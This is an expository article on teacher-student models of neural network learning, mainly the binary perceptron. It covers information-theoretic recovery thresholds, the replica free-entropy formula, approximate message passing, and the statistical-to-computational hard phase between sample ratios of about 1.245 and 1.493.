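# Teacher-student models of neural network learning, and why a learnable task can still be computationally hard

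## The set-up: a teacher network, a student and random data

A teacher-student model is a mathematical model of learning from examples. It has two neural networks, a teacher and a student. A theorist draws the teacher's weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) at random, and the teacher labels random inputs. The student receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and a training algorithm adjusts it until it imitates the teacher as well as the examples allow.

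Theorists use the teacher-student model because they know the probability distribution of everything in it, and can therefore calculate how many examples the student needs. An engineer training a network on photographs doesn't know their distribution. If the network fails, the engineer cannot easily tell whether the photographs held too little information or the training algorithm missed information that was there. In a teacher-student model, theorists can tell these failures apart, and they often find tasks for which the examples contain enough information but no known fast algorithm can learn from them.

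Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* begins with a perceptron that must decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. This one has 20 inputs, one for each digit. It can do the task perfectly with weights of 512, 256 and so on down to 1 for the digits of one number, and the same values with a minus sign for the other. Engel and Van den Broeck started from random weights, showed the perceptron some random examples, and corrected it after each mistake until it got all of them right. They then counted its errors over all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs and averaged the result over 1,000 random training sets. The error starts at 50%, the same as guessing, and is already small after a few hundred examples. The weights for the leading digits settle first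 because those digits decide most comparisons. Correct weights for the first three digits of each number already give the right answer for 15 inputs in 16. Few examples contain information about the last digits, so the remaining error shrinks slowly.

### Origins

The teacher-student model came out of physics. In work published in 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated what share of all possible perceptron weights reproduces a given set of labels. If the labels are arbitrary, there is no rule to discover. Gardner and Bernard Derrida published *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* in 1989, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues credit them with introducing the teacher-student setting for the perceptron (*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, 2017). In a conference talk, Krzakala also listed Carnevali and Patarnello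 (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) as sources of the idea.

Over the next few years physicists calculated learning curves, which give the student's error as a function of the number of examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also treated rules that the student's architecture cannot represent exactly. In some of the curves, the error stays high and then drops abruptly at a particular number of examples, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. According to the history in *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), machine-learning researchers mostly took little notice because they wanted guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of inputs. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, tried to reconcile the two approaches by proving bounds that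 can be considerably tighter than the distribution-free ones and can also drop abruptly.

Interest in these models returned after about 2016. That year, Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit random labels, although the same kind of network predicts well when trained on true ones. A guarantee that also covers random labels cannot explain these good predictions, whereas the physicists' models had described typical cases from the start. For teachers with one hidden direction, Barbier and colleagues later proved formulas that physicists had derived non-rigorously decades before. The teacher-student setting has also spread beyond perceptrons. Thériault's 2024/2025 doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, applies it to restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn to generate data.

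### The model step by step

The set-up begins with the planted weights, a vector w⋆ of d numbers drawn independently from a known distribution, usually the standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) or a fair coin flip between +1 and −1 (binary weights).

Then come n inputs. Each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For every input the teacher computes a weighted sum,

z = (w⋆ · x) / √d,

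where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The division by √d keeps z at ordinary size however large d is; z is itself a standard Gaussian number, exactly so for binary weights and very nearly so for Gaussian ones. The label is a function of z. Without noise it is y = g(z), for instance g(z) = sign(z). With noise it also depends on a random number A, fresh for each example, as in y = z + A or y = sign(z + A).

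The student receives the n pairs of inputs and labels, and authors differ on what else it may use. In Engel and Van den Broeck's set-up, the student has no access to the teacher's architecture. Barbier and colleagues let the student use the distribution of the weights, the function g and the law of the noise, which is everything except the random draws. They chose this because a student with less knowledge cannot do better. The Bayes-optimal learner uses all of this knowledge perfectly, with no limit on computing time, by averaging over every weight vector in proportion to its probability given the data. No student can learn more from the same n examples.

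The Gaussian inputs are the least realistic part of the set-up. Photographs of cats and dogs form clusters even without labels, but Gaussian inputs have no such structure. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, calls this in a sense a worst case, because the inputs alone contain no information about the rule. But Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that for large d and independent input entries, the perceptron calculation depends only on the entries' mean and variance, so inputs of ±1 give the same answer.

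### Why the number of examples grows with the dimension

In a small network, every quantity depends on the particular random draw. To remove this dependence, theorists let the input dimension d go to infinity, usually keeping the sample ratio α = n/d fixed, where n is the number of samples.

When n is much smaller than d, the student can learn little about w⋆, because the labels depend only on the components of w⋆ along the n inputs. If the weights are Gaussian, the part of w⋆ at right angles to all the inputs remains completely unknown, and the directions spanned by the inputs contain only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w⋆. With one example per hundred dimensions, even the best student therefore reaches a cosine of at most about 0.1 with the teacher. If the weights are binary, w⋆ contains d bits and each ±1 label supplies at most one, so no student can determine the weights when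 α is below 1. For many teachers, then, the student's performance changes mainly when α is of order 1. But the usual algorithms need far more data for some polynomial teachers, and very wide networks have more unknowns to learn.

With α fixed and d large, a single random data set gives nearly the same result as an average over many. The similarity of two weight vectors is an average of d products, and such averages usually vary little when d is large. For example, two unrelated random weight vectors have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, which is 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.01 at d = 10,000. The student's weights depend on the data, however, so the general result needs a proof. Barbier and colleagues prove it for teachers with one hidden direction. They show that, for almost every α, the similarity between the teacher and a weight vector drawn at random from the Bayes-optimal learner's distribution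 converges to a single number as d grows. A problem with 2^d possible binary weight vectors can therefore be described by a few numbers, which physicists call order parameters.

Some quantities do not settle in this way. One is the number of binary weight vectors that fit all the labels so far, which each new example multiplies by a random factor below 1. An exercise in Lucibello and Malatesta's notes illustrates the problem with such products. The product of 50 random numbers, each spread evenly between 1 and 2, averages about 640 million, but a typical product is nearer 240 million, because rare, very large products pull the average up. With 1,000 factors, the average is some 200 million times the typical value. The logarithm of the product is a sum, which does settle, so theorists average the logarithm of the count. This average divided by d is the free entropy.

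### Overlap and error

The overlap m between the student weights w and the teacher weights w⋆ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is w · w⋆ divided by the product of their lengths. A random guess has overlap 0 in the limit of large d, and a perfect match has overlap 1. For binary weights, a student with a fraction f of its signs wrong has overlap 1 − 2f.

A student achieves weak recovery if its overlap stays above some positive constant as d grows, however small that constant is, and perfect recovery if its overlap tends to 1. Barbier and colleagues prefer the term "almost exact recovery" for the second case, because the average error per weight goes to zero but a few weights may still be wrong. Perfect recovery typically requires labels without noise. When w⋆ and −w⋆ produce identical labels, no student can determine the sign, so theorists use the absolute value of the overlap.

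The generalisation error measures performance instead of resemblance. For labels of ±1 it is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random input, and for real-valued labels it is usually the mean squared difference. When teacher and student both output a sign, one can read the error off the overlap. Take the plane that contains w and w⋆. Only the component of an input within this plane affects either output, and for a Gaussian input it points in every direction with equal probability. Each network splits the plane into two halves, +1 and −1, along a line at right angles to its weights. If the angle between w and w⋆ is θ, the two dividing lines also cross at angle θ, and the networks disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. The wedges take up 2θ out of the full 2π, so

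error = θ/π = arccos(m)/π.

| Overlap m | Angle | Error on new inputs | Wrong signs, if weights are binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 25% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, a student with 199 of every 200 signs right still misclassifies about one input in 22, because near m = 1 the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − m.

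A low error on the training examples does not guarantee a low error on new inputs. Lucibello and Malatesta consider labels chosen by coin toss. A perceptron with binary weights can fit these labels perfectly when α is below about 0.833, but its error on new inputs is still 50%.

### Hermite polynomials

For teachers whose output is not a sign, the link between overlap and error runs through a family of polynomials tailored to Gaussian numbers. The first four Hermite polynomials are

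He₁(z) = z
He₂(z) = z² − 1
He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

The subtractions make the Hermite polynomials mutually uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian. For example, z³ correlates with z, and subtracting 3z removes that correlation. Any reasonable function g is a sum of a constant and multiples of Hermite polynomials. The squared teacher is z² = 1 + He₂(z). The sign function contains He₁ with coefficient √(2/π), about 0.8, but no He₂, because the sign function is odd and He₂ is even.

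Let z be the teacher's weighted sum for some input and z′ the student's. If their weights have overlap m, the average of He_j(z) times He_k(z′) is zero when j and k differ, and proportional to m^k when they are equal. *Wonders of high-dimensions* (Loureiro, 2024) uses the same identity for pairs of hidden units. The identity determines how much a small overlap reduces the student's error. If the student applies the same function as the teacher and that function is y = z, its squared error is 2(1 − m), so an overlap of 0.1 reduces the error by 10% from its value at zero overlap. With y = z² the error is 4(1 − m²), and the same overlap reduces it by 1%. With y = He₃(z) the reduction is 0.1%. In high dimension the starting overlap is much smaller than 0.1, so if the teacher has no low-degree terms, the error gives the student almost no information about how to adjust its weights.

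### The teachers

A single-index teacher is one whose label depends on the input only through one weighted sum, z. The oldest is the perceptron with binary weights, y = sign(z) with every weight +1 or −1. The squared teacher, y = z², models phase retrieval, a problem from optics and X-ray crystallography where detectors record the strength of a wave but not its phase. Theorists often use y = |z| instead, which contains the same information. Polynomial teachers, such as y = He₃(z), let a theorist choose which Hermite degrees are present. The ReLU teacher, y = max(0, z), uses the rectified linear unit found in many practical networks. About half of its labels are zero, and a zero label means only that z was not positive.

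Other teachers have several hidden directions. Loureiro (2026), in *A Statistical Physics Perspective On the theory of Machine Learning*, writes them all as y = g(z₁, …, z_r), a function of several weighted sums of the input. The committee machine, for example, adds up the outputs of a fixed number of hidden units. These units are interchangeable, so training has to determine which student unit imitates which teacher unit. In the two-unit example in *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks*, both student units first behave like a single perceptron, and later each imitates a different teacher unit. If the number of hidden units instead grows in proportion to the input dimension d, the teacher has on the order of d² unknown weights, so the natural measure of data is the quadratic sample ratio α₂ = n/d².

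### Two questions about every teacher

We can ask two questions about any teacher. The first, which concerns only information, is whether the examples determine its weights, at least approximately. They do if nearly all the weight vectors that fit the data lie close to w⋆, even if finding one of them would take longer than the age of the universe. The second is whether an algorithm can find such weights in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of d. This definition is lenient, since even d²⁰ counts, but it excludes exhaustive search.

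A perceptron with 100 binary weights has 2¹⁰⁰ possible weight settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Given enough examples to single out the teacher, a computer could find it by trying every setting and keeping the one that fits. At a billion billion settings per second, this would take about 40,000 years. Adding ten weights would multiply the time by 1,024, to about 41 million years. By contrast, an algorithm that takes d³ steps, where d is the number of weights, needs a million steps at d = 100 and about 1.3 million at d = 110.

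A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. If the teacher is linear and noiseless, y = z, there are infinitely many candidate weight vectors, but d examples give d linear equations in d unknowns, which a computer can solve in about d³ steps. The perceptron with continuous weights can also be solved efficiently. Lucibello and Malatesta picture its weights as points on a sphere, with each example ruling out half of the sphere. The remaining region is convex, so it has no holes or separate pieces, and an algorithm can find a point in it in polynomial time. Binary weights occupy only the corners of a cube inside that sphere. The corners that fit the data may lie far apart, with none that fit in between, so an algorithm that improves its guess step by step can get stuck.

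Classical complexity theory does not settle the matter either. Most learning problems are NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance of them in polynomial time. But the worst instances may be contrived ones that random data almost never produce. The teacher-student model concerns typical instances, and their difficulty can change with α. For some teachers there is a range of α, called the hard phase, in which the examples determine the weights but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds them.

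## How many examples contain enough information

For a perceptron with binary weights and noiseless labels, y = sign(z), some binary vectors other than the teacher's may also label every training input correctly. While many of these "wrong students" remain, even the Bayes-optimal learner cannot tell which vector is the teacher's. The information-theoretic threshold for perfect recovery is therefore the sample ratio at which the wrong students disappear, and we can estimate it by counting them.

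### Counting the wrong students

Let q be the overlap between a student and the teacher. The student has a fraction (1 + q)/2 of its signs right, and the number of binary vectors with that property is about exp(d · H((1 + q)/2)). Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). A new example contradicts the student with probability arccos(q)/π, so the student fits all αd examples with probability (1 − arccos(q)/π)^(αd). Multiplying the two gives

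expected number of wrong students at overlap q ≈ exp( d · [ H((1 + q)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(q)/π) ] ).

If the bracket is negative, the expected number shrinks exponentially with d. For each overlap, the bracket changes sign at one value of α:

| Overlap q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α at which the bracket is zero | 1.387 | 1.431 | 1.448 | 1.441 | 1.281 | 0.683 |

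The largest value is about 1.448, near q = 0.7. Above it, the expected number of wrong students vanishes at every overlap. The probability that at least one wrong student exists is at most this expected number, so it vanishes too, and only the teacher is left.

An earlier proof, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, needed α = 2.0821. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, found that the expected number of wrong students that fit every example stops growing exponentially at α = 1.44797. Haussler and colleagues applied the same counting argument to any finite class of functions. They grouped the functions by error and compared the number in each group with the probability that a function with that error fits every example.

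The last columns of the table show that the teacher has no close neighbours among the students that fit the data. If d = 10,000 and α = 1, flipping one of the teacher's weights gives a vector whose overlap with the teacher is 0.9998. The angle between the two is about 0.02 radians, so the altered vector mislabels 0.64% of inputs, or about 64 of the 10,000 examples. The chance that it mislabels none is about e⁻⁶⁴. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that when labels are chosen by coin toss, with no teacher, nearly all vectors that fit the data are isolated in the same way.

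### Why the average overcounts

The count proves that α = 1.448 is enough, but the true threshold is lower. At α = 1.35 and d = 1,000, the expected number of wrong students is around e³⁰, or ten trillion, yet a typical data set of that size has none. The average is high because rare data sets have an enormous number of wrong students.

Some of these rare data sets arise because the teacher's weighted sum z happens to be large for many inputs. A student at overlap 0.7 gives the right label with probability 0.975 when z is 2, but only 0.54 when z is 0.1, so a huge number of students at that overlap can fit a data set with many large sums. We can remove this effect by fixing the teacher's sums at their typical spread and averaging only over the rest of the randomness. The bracket then becomes H((1 + q)/2) plus α times the average of ln Φ(q|z|/√(1 − q²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution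 of a standard Gaussian, and the estimated threshold drops from 1.448 to about 1.37.

The rest of the overcount comes from similarities among the wrong students. As Haussler and colleagues point out, adding survival probabilities gives a tight bound only if the survival of one student excludes that of another. Students that rarely disagree tend to survive together. To account for this as well, we need the typical value of the logarithm of the count.

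### The posterior and the free entropy

For other teachers, with continuous weights or noisy labels, there may be nothing to count, because every weight vector is possible to some degree. The posterior replaces the list of survivors. It is the probability of each weight vector w given the data, and by Bayes' rule it equals

P(w | data) = (1/Z) · P₀(w) · P_out(y₁ | z₁) · … · P_out(yₙ | zₙ).

P₀ is the distribution from which the theorist drew the planted weights, zᵢ is the sum w · xᵢ/√d that the candidate weights w would produce on input i, and P_out(y | z) is the probability of label y when the sum is z. The normalisation Z is the sum over all w of the expression to its right, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The free entropy is (1/d) ln Z.

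For the noiseless binary perceptron, each factor P_out is 1 if w gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The posterior is then uniform over the vectors that label every example correctly, and Z is their number divided by 2^d. Counting each vector as 1 instead of 2^−d raises the free entropy by ln 2, so it starts at 0.693 with no data and reaches 0 when only the teacher is left. The binary examples below use this convention.

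The free entropy also measures information. Each new example multiplies Z by the probability that the Bayes-optimal learner gave to the label before seeing it, so Z barely changes if the learner could predict the label and halves if two labels seemed equally likely. On average, ln Z therefore falls by the information that the labels carry about the teacher, plus the entropy of any label noise.

### The replica calculation

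Physicists calculate the average of ln Z with the replica method. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, describes the usual four stages. It starts from the identity

average of ln Z = limit, as k → 0, of (1/k) · ln(average of Zᵏ).

If k is a whole number, Zᵏ is the normalisation for k students, called replicas, that all learn from the same data. Averaging over the data couples the replicas, and one can write this coupling in terms of their mutual overlaps. When d is large, a single set of overlaps dominates the sum, and one finds it by maximising. One then guesses a pattern for the overlaps, usually that all pairs of replicas have the same one (replica symmetry), and extends the result from whole numbers down to k = 0. Nothing guarantees that this extension is valid, or that the limits k → 0 and d → ∞ can be exchanged.

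In a teacher-student model, replica symmetry leaves two unknowns, the overlap between two students and the overlap between a student and the teacher. The Nishimori identity makes them equal. Given the data, the teacher's weights follow the posterior, so the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a student drawn from it. Replacing the teacher with another independently drawn student therefore leaves any average over data sets unchanged, so two such students overlap with each other, on average, as much as either overlaps with the teacher.

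### The formula for one hidden direction

A single number q then remains. For weights with variance 1, the free entropy for large d is the highest value, over all q from 0 to 1, of the potential

f(q) = minimum over r ≥ 0 of [ ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2 ],

with

ψ(r) = average of ln ∫ P₀(w) exp(r w w⋆ + √r w ζ − r w²/2) dw,

Ψ(q) = average of ln ∫ P_out(y | √q V + √(1 − q) ξ) φ(ξ) dξ.

The term ψ(r) is, up to a constant, the free entropy of the problem of estimating a single planted weight w⋆ from the number √r w⋆ + ζ, where ζ is standard Gaussian noise. A larger r makes the signal from the weight stronger relative to the noise.

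Ψ(q) is the average logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the actual value of a single label. The teacher's weighted sum has a part √q V that the student knows and a part √(1 − q) ξ that it doesn't, both Gaussian, and φ is the standard Gaussian density. For y = sign(z), −Ψ is 0.693 nats at q = 0, where each label carries a full bit of information. It is exactly 0.5 at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 1. Ψ is multiplied by α because there are α labels per weight.

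The term −rq/2 links the two problems so that the formula does not count the same information twice. At the best q and r, the formula's derivatives with respect to q and r are zero, which gives q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q). So the labels determine how clear a signal the student gets about each weight, the clarity of that signal determines the overlap, and the overlap determines how much information the next label provides.

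The value of q that maximizes f is the overlap between the teacher and a student drawn from the posterior. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. For teachers with several hidden units, q becomes a matrix.

### Peaks that slide

The linear teacher y = z with Gaussian weights is simple enough to solve by hand. In the limit of vanishing noise,

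f(q) = q/2 + ((1 − α)/2) · ln(1 − q) + a constant.

For α below 1, f is largest at q = α, so the overlap grows in proportion to the number of examples. Above α = 1, the coefficient of the logarithm is negative, so f rises without limit as q approaches 1. Recovery is then perfect, as it must be, because d linear equations determine d unknowns.

If the labels are signs and the weights still Gaussian, the potential is

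f(q) = q/2 + ½ ln(1 − q) + αΨ(q).

The logarithm tends to minus infinity as q approaches 1, and Ψ can't offset this because it always lies between −0.693 and 0. So the peak moves towards 1 as α grows but never reaches it. This is because a continuous weight takes infinitely many bits to specify exactly, while a sign label supplies at most one. Barbier and colleagues found the same smooth improvement when some of the weights are exactly zero and the others Gaussian.

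### Peaks that jump

With binary weights, the entropy that the student has to give up to reach q = 1 is only ln 2 per weight, which is finite. Perfect recovery can therefore compete with partial recovery. For y = sign(z) the potential has these heights:

| | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.354 | 0.291 | 0.142 | 0 |
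| α = 1 | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.028 | 0 |
| α = 1.245 | −0.170 | −0.065 | −0.018 | 0.000 | −0.027 | 0 |
| α = 1.5 | −0.347 | −0.215 | −0.146 | −0.100 | −0.085 | 0 |

The height at q = 1 is always 0, because the teacher always fits its own labels and has no fitting vectors close by. At small α there is a higher peak at partial overlap. As examples are added, this peak gets lower and moves right, from about q = 0.3 at α = 0.5 to about 0.56 at α = 1. Near α = 1.245 it reaches q ≈ 0.7 and its height falls to zero. With any more examples, q = 1 is the highest point, and the overlap of the Bayes-optimal learner's draws jumps from about 0.7 to 1.

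Physicists had found this transition by 1990. *Learning from examples in large neural networks (1990)* reports a discontinuous transition to perfect generalisation for discrete weights, with a range of sample sizes in which the perfect state coexists with a worse but locally stable one. This worse state is the potential's lower peak at partial overlap, which disappears when α reaches about 1.49. It can trap algorithms such as approximate message passing (AMP), as the next section explains.

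Barbier and colleagues give the threshold as 1.249, but Scardecchia gives 1.245, as does *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025). The heights in the table support 1.245. The difference most likely comes from numerical precision, because Barbier and colleagues did not formally bound the errors in evaluating the integrals.

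The student needs 1.245 labels per weight, even though each weight holds only one bit, because labels become less informative during training. As the student learns, it can predict more of the labels, and a predictable label gives it little new information. Averaged over all of learning, a label provides 0.80 bits.

A teacher avoids this waste if the student's estimate stays uncorrelated with the teacher's weights until there are enough examples to recover them exactly. The symmetric door, y = sign(|z| − K), does this when the weights are binary and K ≈ 0.6745. Its label depends on whether the weighted sum z lies inside a band around zero, and this K makes both labels equally common. The highest point of the potential stays at q = 0 until α = 1, then jumps to q = 1. Before the jump, the student can predict each new label no better than chance, so each label supplies one bit, and d labels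 supply the d bits needed to determine the weights. Benedetti and colleagues found that for teachers whose output flips between +1 and −1 as z grows, the threshold approaches the same limit, α = 1, as the flips become more frequent.

### What Barbier and colleagues proved

Barbier and colleagues proved that the free entropy converges to the maximum of f(q). They also proved that for almost every α, namely whenever the highest point is unique, its position determines the overlap and the optimal error on new inputs. Their assumptions are mild:

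- The inputs have independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded third moment. They need not be Gaussian.
- The weights are independent draws from a distribution with a finite third moment and at least two possible values. The theorem on the overlap requires all moments to be finite.
- The teacher function is continuous almost everywhere, which allows jumps like that of the sign function, and its outputs are not too heavy-tailed.
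- Either the labels take whole-number values, or they contain some Gaussian noise, however weak.

The student must also know everything about the model except the random draws. The proof uses the Nishimori identity at two essential steps, and the formula fails for a student with wrong assumptions.

The proof connects the real learning problem to one that is easy to solve, using a parameter t that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the student has the real data. At t = 1 it has a noisy copy of every weight and, for every example, a label whose underlying sum it partly knows. These are the two one-number problems behind ψ and Ψ, so the free entropy at t = 1 is known. In between, the student has a mixture of the two kinds of data. As t increases, the free entropy changes by a simple amount plus a remainder that depends on how far the overlap is from a chosen value. Barbier and colleagues showed that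 the overlap hardly fluctuates, and they made the chosen value track it by solving a differential equation in t. The remainder then vanishes. Two choices of path give a lower and an upper bound on the free entropy, and the bounds coincide.

Random labels were much harder to analyze. The Nishimori identity does not hold without a teacher, and Gong and Li note that the typical number of fitting vectors should be exponentially smaller than the average at every α. Krauth and Mézard predicted a limit of α ≈ 0.833 for such labels in 1989. Ding and Sun proved that this value is a lower bound and Huang proved that it is an upper bound, but both proofs depended on unverified numerical conditions. Shmalo verified these conditions in July 2026 in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, which completed the proof.

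### From the overlap to the error

The student minimises the squared error on the weights by using the posterior average, ŵ, rather than a single draw from the posterior. The normalised inner product of ŵ with the teacher, ŵ · w⋆/d, is q, and by the Nishimori identity ‖ŵ‖²/d is also q. The squared error per weight is therefore 1 − 2q + q = 1 − q, and the cosine between ŵ and the teacher is q/√q = √q.

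For sign labels, the student that uses ŵ makes the fewest possible mistakes, and its error on new inputs is arccos(√q)/π. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this formula for Gaussian weights, but it also holds for binary weights. At α = 1 the binary perceptron has q ≈ 0.56, so the optimal student mislabels 23% of new inputs, compared with 31% for a student drawn at random from the posterior. Just below the threshold the two errors are 19% and 26%, and above it both are zero.

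For real-valued labels, the best prediction is the average label given the information available to the student. Its mean squared error is the average of the squared label minus the average of the squared prediction. With y = z², this equals 2(1 − q²). At q = 0 the error is 2, the variance of the labels, because the student can do no better than always predict their mean. Inserting ŵ into the teacher's function would give a larger error, because that ignores the student's uncertainty about z.

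With the squared teacher, w⋆ and −w⋆ fit the data equally well, so their contributions to the posterior average cancel and ŵ is zero however many examples there are. Barbier and colleagues therefore also measure the error on the products of pairs of weights, which do not change when all the signs flip. By their theorem, this error tends to 1 − q².

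## Message passing and the hard phase

The Bayes-optimal learner averages over every weight vector that the data allow. With 10,000 binary weights, there can be up to 2^10,000 such vectors. Approximate message passing (AMP) estimates the same average with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Whether the estimate is right depends on the shape of the potential f(q).

### What the algorithm stores and computes

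AMP is a shortened form of belief propagation, an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between the unknowns and the data. In belief propagation, every weight exchanges separate messages with every example. With 10,000 weights and α = 1.35, there are 13,500 examples and therefore 135 million weight-example pairs. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, derive AMP by expanding the belief-propagation equations for large d, which leaves only one number per weight and one per example, 23,500 in all.

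The number for weight j is a_j, the current estimate of its posterior average, which lies between −1 and 1 if the weights are binary. The number for example i is g_i, which measures how strongly the label yᵢ pulls the student's weighted sum up or down. In each round AMP first updates the examples,

V = average of (1 − a_j²) over all weights,

ω_i = a · xᵢ/√d − V g_i (with g_i from the previous round),

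g_i = (mean of z given the label yᵢ − ω_i)/V, where z is Gaussian with mean ω_i and variance V,

and then the weights,

λ = α · average of g_i² over all examples,

h_j = Σᵢ x_ij g_i/√d + λ a_j,

a_j = tanh(h_j).

ω_i is the student's best guess of the teacher's weighted sum on example i, and V is its uncertainty about that guess. Suppose V = 1 and each label is the sign of the teacher's weighted sum. If ω_i is 2, a label of +1 agrees with the guess and g_i is only 0.06, but a label of −1 gives g_i = −2.4. The field h_j combines the g_i values from all the examples and equals half the log-odds that weight j is +1. For weights that are not binary, another function replaces the tanh.

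Each round multiplies by the n × d table of inputs twice. In this example, that takes about 270 million elementary products, which a laptop does in well under a second.

### Why the correction terms are needed

Without the term V g_i, AMP would count its own earlier output as new evidence. In the previous round, example i added x_ij g_i/√d to the field of every weight j. The slope of the tanh is 1 − a_j², so this moved a_j by about (1 − a_j²) x_ij g_i/√d. Each shift is tiny, but when AMP computes the weighted sum for the same example again, it multiplies every shift by x_ij/√d and adds up all d of them. Since x_ij² averages 1, the total is V g_i, which does not shrink as d grows. Subtracting V g_i removes this feedback. Each estimate a_j also feeds back into its own field through all the examples, and the term λ a_j cancels that effect. Physicists call both terms Onsager corrections.

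Once the echoes are removed, the field of each weight behaves like r w⋆_j + √r ζ, where ζ is standard Gaussian noise. Estimating w⋆_j from this field is the one-weight problem that ψ(r) describes in the free-entropy formula. AMP therefore splits a problem with d unknowns into d separate one-weight problems, and λ is its running estimate of r.

### State evolution

Let q be the overlap a · w⋆/d between AMP's estimate and the teacher. For large d, a recursion called state evolution predicts q after every round t:

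r_t = 2αΨ′(q_{t−1}), q_t = 2ψ′(r_t).

The first equation turns the old overlap into a signal strength, and the second turns the signal strength into a new overlap. For binary weights, the second equation is q = average of tanh(r + √r ζ). Mathematicians have proved that state evolution is exact as d goes to infinity, and its predictions are also accurate at moderate d. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, ran AMP on perceptrons with 1,000 binary weights and coin-toss labels, and the overlaps agreed with the theoretical curve.

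For the binary perceptron with y = sign(z), state evolution gives these overlaps:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| α = 1.35 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| α = 1.6 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

At α = 1.35 the examples already determine the teacher, so the best possible overlap is 1, yet AMP stops at 0.76.

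The reason is that state evolution climbs the potential f(q) from the previous section. Its two equations, with q and r held constant from round to round, are the conditions for f to be flat, as Barbier and colleagues point out. Away from these flat points, the slope of f tells us the direction of movement. Let r(q) be the signal strength that a student needs to hold the overlap q. Then

f′(q) = ½ [2αΨ′(q) − r(q)].

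If f slopes upwards at q, the labels provide a stronger signal than the student needs to keep its overlap at q, so the overlap grows. A round of AMP cannot take the student from the left of a peak to its right, because ψ′ and Ψ′ are both increasing. Starting from q = 0, AMP therefore ends at the first peak it reaches, even if a later one is higher.

For teachers such as y = z², f has zero slope at q = 0, so AMP needs a small perturbation to start.

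### Impossible, hard and easy

The potential of the binary perceptron has a different shape at each of the three sample ratios in the table:

| | First peak | Dip after it | Height at q = 1 | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | height 0.11 at q ≈ 0.56 | yes | 0 | impossible |
| α = 1.35 | height −0.04 at q ≈ 0.76 | height −0.06 at q ≈ 0.96 | 0 | hard |
| α = 1.6 | none before q = 1 | none | 0 | easy |

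At α = 1 the first peak is also the highest. AMP stops there and matches the Bayes-optimal error. No algorithm can recover the teacher perfectly, because too many wrong students fit the data. At α = 1.35, in the hard phase, the highest point is at q = 1, but AMP stops at the lower peak. At α = 1.6 the potential rises all the way to q = 1, and AMP recovers the teacher.

Some teachers have no hard phase. When the labels are signs and the teacher's weights are either Gaussian or a mixture of zeros and Gaussian numbers, Barbier and colleagues find that AMP reaches the optimal error at every α.

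### The binary perceptron between 1.245 and 1.493

The hard phase of the binary perceptron begins at the information-theoretic threshold, α ≈ 1.245, and ends at the algorithmic threshold, which Barbier and colleagues put at 1.493. With 10,000 weights, about 12,450 examples determine the teacher, but AMP needs about 14,930 to find it.

The algorithmic threshold is the sample ratio at which the lower peak and the dip after it merge and disappear. Benedetti and colleagues compute it by finding an overlap where the first and second derivatives of the potential are both zero. For the binary perceptron, this overlap is q ≈ 0.89.

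AMP still learns a good deal in the hard phase. Its error on new inputs is arccos(√q)/π, where q is its value at the lower peak. The error falls from 19% at the start of the hard phase to 16% at α = 1.35 and about 11% just before the end, then drops to zero. The optimal error is zero throughout the phase. If we round AMP's estimates at α = 1.35 to +1 or −1, about 8% of the signs are wrong, and more rounds do not correct them.

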